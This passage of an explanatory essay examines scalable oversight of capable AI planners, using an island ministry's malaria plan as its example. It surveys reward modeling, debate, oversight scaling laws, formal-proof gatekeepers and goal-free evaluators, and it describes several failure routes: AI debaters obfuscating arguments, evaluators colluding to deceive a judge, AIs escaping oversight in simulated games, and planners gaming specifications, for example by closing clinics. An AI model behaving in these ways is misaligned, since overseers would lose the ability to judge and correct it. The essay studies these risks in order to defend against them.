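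This describes only the foresight that the training instils. A language model has already learned a great deal about planning from human writing, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee what the model will do. The size of the steps also matters. If the ministry treats "write the ten-year plan" as one step, the AI can do all its planning inside that step, and the overseer must again judge a six-page draft. The researchers advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately, which might mean very small steps for a very capable AI.

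Small steps need a great many ratings. A person who spent ten seconds rating each of a million steps would need about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. In the programming and loan experiments, the researchers had a fixed copy of the same Gemini model they were training rate the first step. A ministry that did this would move much of its planning into the AI that rates the steps.

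## Who evaluates the evaluators?

If an AI rates the monthly proposals, the minister needs some reason to trust its ratings. She brought it in because she couldn't rate so many steps herself, so she can't check all of its ratings either. She might ask another AI to check them, but then she needs a reason to trust that one.

A plan too complex for people to judge needs an AI evaluator. If people can't judge the evaluator's work either, it needs an evaluator of its own, and so on. This regress has the same form as the planning regress, but it could keep the minister from ever signing, because each approval has to wait for another, whereas the planning regress could keep the drafting from starting.

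As with the levels of planning, the series of checks need not be endless or take long if each check takes much less time than the work it checks. The minister can also test an evaluator without following its reasoning. Her staff could slip fifty plans with deliberate faults into the pile and count how many of them the evaluator rejects. But this tests only for faults the staff know how to plant, and she wanted AI evaluators partly to catch faults her staff would miss.

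### Helpers for the judge

One early proposal was to let AIs trained on easier jobs help people judge AIs trained on harder ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, started from a method in which people rate an AI's behaviour and a second system, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Those predictions then serve as the rewards that train the AI. On the island, the recursive version might go like this:

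1. The ministry trains several simple helpers. One checks budgets, another summarises the evidence on insecticides, and another lists villages that a plan leaves out. The staff can judge this work unaided.
2. The minister uses the helpers' reports to rate ten-year malaria plans, and her ratings train a planner.
3. The planner then helps her judge something larger, such as a plan for the whole health service.

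The series of evaluators ends at the simple helpers, which are its base case. For this to work, each helper's job must be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues expected this to hold for many tasks, because they thought evaluating an outcome was often easier than producing the right behaviour. But the minister has to rate the plan before there is an outcome. They also listed delayed effects, such as those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, among the things people find hard to judge.

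Someone also has to divide up the evaluation. Leike and colleagues warn that the division must cover everything, because the new AI may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no helper assesses the maternity wards, the planner can earn better ratings by moving their nurses elsewhere. Choosing the helpers therefore takes much the same foresight as choosing the tasks, so the planning regress recurs in the evaluation. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the division and another point out what it omits.

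"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" leaves open whether the AI helpers' mistakes would grow or fade from one round to the next. A reward model can go wrong when nobody keeps correcting it. In an Atari experiment reproduced in the paper, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new AI from scratch. The AI's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed. Continued human feedback could have corrected this, but people do a smaller share of the evaluation with each round of the recursive method.

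### What extra levels of oversight do

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify a similar arrangement, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven.

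From these games they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final AI were 400 points above the original overseer in general ability. These are the estimates with the best number of levels for each game:

| What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Find a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |
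| Pick the right side in a debate | 51.7% |

A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks beside the others. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

Extra levels make each gap smaller, but every level has to succeed. Suppose the final AI is 800 points above the trusted overseer, and skill at the oversight job rises point for point with general ability. The formula that Engels and colleagues use then gives these chances that every level succeeds:

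| Levels of oversight | If the job gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally able AIs | If the job favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | less than 0.01% |

In the middle column, adding a few levels helps a lot, but adding too many does harm. In the last column, every added level makes things worse. So it matters a great deal whether checking malaria plans is easier than sneaking a bad one through. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about something close to this.

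The four games differed in this respect. In the debates, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. In the programming game, the side hiding the fault gained more from general ability than the side looking for it, though mainly because its programs worked more often. Stronger models didn't hide working faults any better.

These are extrapolations from simple games. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and deception on instruction may not resemble real deception. Their calculation also treats the levels as independent, but real levels could pass errors on to each other or correct them. A ministry could also refuse to use a planner so much more capable than its best overseer. Even so, a success rate of one in ten is far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. The paper notes that American regulators want the chance of damage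 to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year.

### Two AIs argue before a judge

In the full version of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge never has to assess the whole plan. One AI defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. The other picks one it thinks is false, and the defender breaks that one down too. They repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

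Suppose an AI in a debate claims that its plan will halve malaria cases in two years, partly because 85 per cent of villagers will take the preventive drugs. Its opponent disputes that figure. The first AI cites a survey of fifty households, and the opponent replies that the survey form lists only thirty. A clerk can settle this by counting the households on the form. The plan may rest on hundreds of other claims, but the debate follows a single branch of the argument, and the clerk settles only this one claim.

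Irving and colleagues proved that, with the right rules, a judge with limited computing power can correctly solve problems far beyond what it could solve alone. But their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters may not be able to. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent can't tell which is false, even when both know that one must be. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose naturally in earlier experiments.

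*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then has to choose a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

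Suppose the prover's argument needs 100 subclaims to be true. One is false, but neither AI knows which. Under the old rules, an opponent who guessed would pick the false one only once in a hundred debates. Under the new rules, the estimator can give each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these figures is wrong, because it doesn't know which subclaim is false either. But if the subclaims are independent, by these estimates there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is false, so the argument fails to establish the plan.

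Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover in this way, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. The argument with 100 subclaims isn't stable, because raising each subclaim's probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance that all of them are true from 37 to 90 per cent. The rules would reject such an argument even if it were correct, because they provide no way to distinguish it from a false one.

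This seems a reasonable loss for the ministry, since a plan that fails if any one of a hundred things goes wrong is probably a bad plan anyway. A plan with spare nurses and a second insecticide in reserve should be easier to defend. (The theorem itself needed a repair. The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.)

In debate, the last evaluator is a human, who judges a small claim instead of a ten-year programme. The proofs assume that the human judges these small claims correctly. A clerk can count the households on a form, but the claim that "villagers will still be taking the drugs in year seven" may never break down into anything a person can check today. There is little direct evidence either way. Experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, with some encouraging results. The debates that Engels and colleagues ran lasted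 three rounds and did not break claims down like this.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Debate also depends on the two AIs really opposing each other, but advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The same worry applies to any system of proposers and evaluators. If they all prefer the same bad plan, adding evaluators may only make the plan look better supported.

Drexler argues in his 2019 report that this sort of collusion is fragile and easy to prevent, even among AIs far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest when a few similar participants deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder when a single defector can ruin it. The ministry could therefore use many critics with different training and let any one expose a fault. It could reward some for finding faults, and give each only the information it needs. It could also use fresh copies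 without memories for each job, so that no critic could return a favour later.

Drexler thinks engineers would want most of these features anyway, because diverse proposals and diverse critics give better answers. He also considers an extreme case in which superintelligent systems work out that others like themselves exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also work out that they face critics unlike themselves, and that cooperating to deceive people would be risky or impossible.

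The argument is persuasive about deliberate collusion, but evaluators can all be wrong without cooperating, just as calls to the same model can all vote for the same error. Even different models may all wrongly classify the island's mosquitoes as indoor biters if their training text was much the same. They would then have no basis for rejecting a plan that relies on bed nets in the north.

Suppose each critic misses one serious fault in five. If their misses are independent, five critics will all miss only about one fault in 3,000. But suppose each critic still misses one fault in five overall, and they share a blind spot that covers one fault in ten, with their other misses independent. All five will then miss about one fault in ten, and a hundred critics with the same blind spot would do no better.

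Drexler's remedy of diversity would help here too, but giving the evaluators different names and roles isn't enough. The ministry would need evaluators that learned about mosquitoes from different evidence, perhaps including an entomologist who has observed them in the north in the evening. Giving every critic a veto would also block good plans. If each critic wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, independently of the others, five critics together reject 41 per cent of the good plans.

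### A proof that a simple program can check

Mathematicians don't have to trust a brilliant colleague whose proof they can check line by line, and a simple program can do the checking if the proof is in a formal language. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wanted to use this fact to control very capable AIs. In 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed an arrangement that would work roughly like this on the island:

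1. AIs build a mathematical model of the mosquitoes, the drugs and the population, and people review it piece by piece.
2. Other AIs help people to state, in the same formal language, what a plan must achieve and what it must avoid.
3. A planner searches for a plan together with a proof that it meets those requirements in the model.
4. A checker tests the proof. Clever AIs may make the checking faster, but they can't make a false proof pass.
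5. Representatives of the people affected read reports on the plan and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to use it.

The model is a large set of models, to allow for what people don't know. If anywhere from 60 to 85 per cent of villagers might take the drugs, the proof has to hold across that whole range. This is stricter than requiring a plan that works on the best estimate.

No AI has to evaluate the checker, so the chain of evaluators ends there. But the proof is about the model, and the island may behave differently. If all the models leave out mosquitoes that bite outdoors, a valid proof will support the wrong plan. One commenter pointed out that an untrusted AI clever enough to find a good plan would also find plans that satisfy the theorem's wording in ways nobody wanted.

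ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, took up the idea with davidad as programme director. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would predict the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. ARIA has since turned to nearer goals and cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA moved that part's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

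Nora Ammann, who succeeded davidad as director, set out the new aims in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also says the programme changed partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for systems that control physical processes.

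A malaria plan is much further off. The nearest work is probably a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the supply works. Ammann lists epidemiology among later uses, but the aim there is to make scientific models easier to audit and combine, and to check them for consistency rather than correctness. With such tools, the ministry might one day prove that its stock-keeping software never loses an order, but it still couldn't prove that the island will be free of malaria in ten years.

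### An evaluator without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose giving the job of evaluator to an AI with no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations, without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part would produce theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions based on those theories. The system could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposal would cause harm, and blocking the proposal if that chance were too high.

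An important feature is that it keeps several theories in play. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the northern mosquitoes bite indoors, in which case a plan has a 90 per cent chance of working. If they bite outdoors, it has a 20 per cent chance. An evaluator that settled on the likelier theory would report 90 per cent. One that weighed both would report

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

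It could also report that most of the doubt concerns where the mosquitoes bite, which the ministry could investigate before spending anything on nets.

A judge with no goals has no reason to favour a plan or to collude with its author. It may still be wrong, so the ministry would need to check it, for example by asking it to forecast next season's cases in each district and comparing the forecasts with the results. That would catch poor short-term forecasts, but an evaluator could do well at these for years and still be wrong about year nine. Bengio and colleagues were also describing a research programme, and it isn't yet clear whether training can produce a very capable AI with no goals.

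### Who writes the specification?

Someone has to choose the statement a proof must establish and define the harm a guardrail must prevent. The ministry might require at least a 90 per cent chance of no malaria cases in years eight to ten. If "cases" means recorded cases, a planner can meet this requirement by closing clinics. The ministry can add that clinics must test as many people as before, and then that no maternity ward may lose nurses, but somebody has to think of each addition.

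Ammann acknowledges that as machines take over more of the proving and checking, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit both carefully. Specifications also involve choices that no proof can settle. Villagers who distrust the health service might accept a slower programme if nobody pressed them to take drugs, while parents in the worst-hit district might not. ARIA is funding work on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. In davidad's original design, a program would calculate a fair bargain between the groups, and their representatives would decide whether to accept it.

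People could at least reuse a specification. The minister, the opposition and the villagers could spend months arguing over a few pages, then apply them to every draft for ten years. davidad hoped for a modest specification that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, without trying to capture everything people value. He compared this to the way laws clearly define some harms.

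But a formal specification may be hard to read. In a Q&A under his proposal, davidad addressed the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements of even a few hundred lines. He replied that at least three people had reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase, and that AI assistants might help. He also warned that reading an assistant's explanation does not replace understanding the specification. If the minister can only read the AI's summary, she faces the dependence problem again, because the AI that wrote the specification is also telling her what it means.

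### Small steps and late mistakes

The ministry could rely less on any evaluator's forecast by trying part of the plan, measuring the results, and changing course if they are bad. A season of spraying in one district tests the insecticide on real mosquitoes, including any that everyone's models left out. Some mistakes show up quickly enough for this to work well, and others don't:

| Mistake in the plan | When the results reveal it | What the ministry can still do |
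|---|---|---|
| Many villagers refuse the drugs | In the first round | Talk to them before the next round |
| Mosquitoes in the north survive the insecticide | In the first spraying season | Buy a different one |
| Nets and walls carry the same insecticide | In about the second year | Change one of them, though some resistance has already spread |
| Nobody trains new planners | When the old ones retire | Train replacements, which takes years |
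| Stopping the programme leaves people without immunity | After it stops | Restart, perhaps during an outbreak |

The clash between the nets and the walls is a hard case even though it shows up fairly early. With the figures from the earlier example, fewer than 1 per cent of the mosquitoes are resistant after one year, so a test of 100 would find no resistant ones about 41 per cent of the time. After two years, 7.5 per cent are resistant and the test would almost certainly find some, but by then the ministry can't return to where it started.

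Smaller steps are easier to reverse but harder to learn from. Suppose a district normally has 100 cases a season, and a new spraying method prevents ten of them. Chance alone would often move the count by ten in either direction, and a dry year could move it much further. To detect the effect, the ministry would have to try the method in many districts, or for several seasons, and compare the results with those from districts that kept the old method, which makes each step larger and slower.

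Results don't need an evaluator the way forecasts do, but the people or AIs who collect and interpret them might. Someone has to notice that recorded cases fell because nurses were filling in a new form. The ministry could send a separate team to test a random sample of villagers, whether or not they had been to a clinic. That check doesn't require anyone to understand the ten-year plan, and the team can repeat it every year.

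Some steps have no reversible version. Suppose the plan includes releasing mosquitoes with a gene designed to spread through the wild population and stop them from carrying malaria. The ministry could release a few hundred in one valley, but if the gene spreads as intended, it won't stay there, and any harm to the rest of the ecosystem might take years to appear. Leike and colleagues thought people would find this sort of delayed effect hard to judge. A trial in cages might reveal some problems, but the ministry would have to rely on a forecast for the rest, and it would need to know beforehand that the release couldn't be undone.
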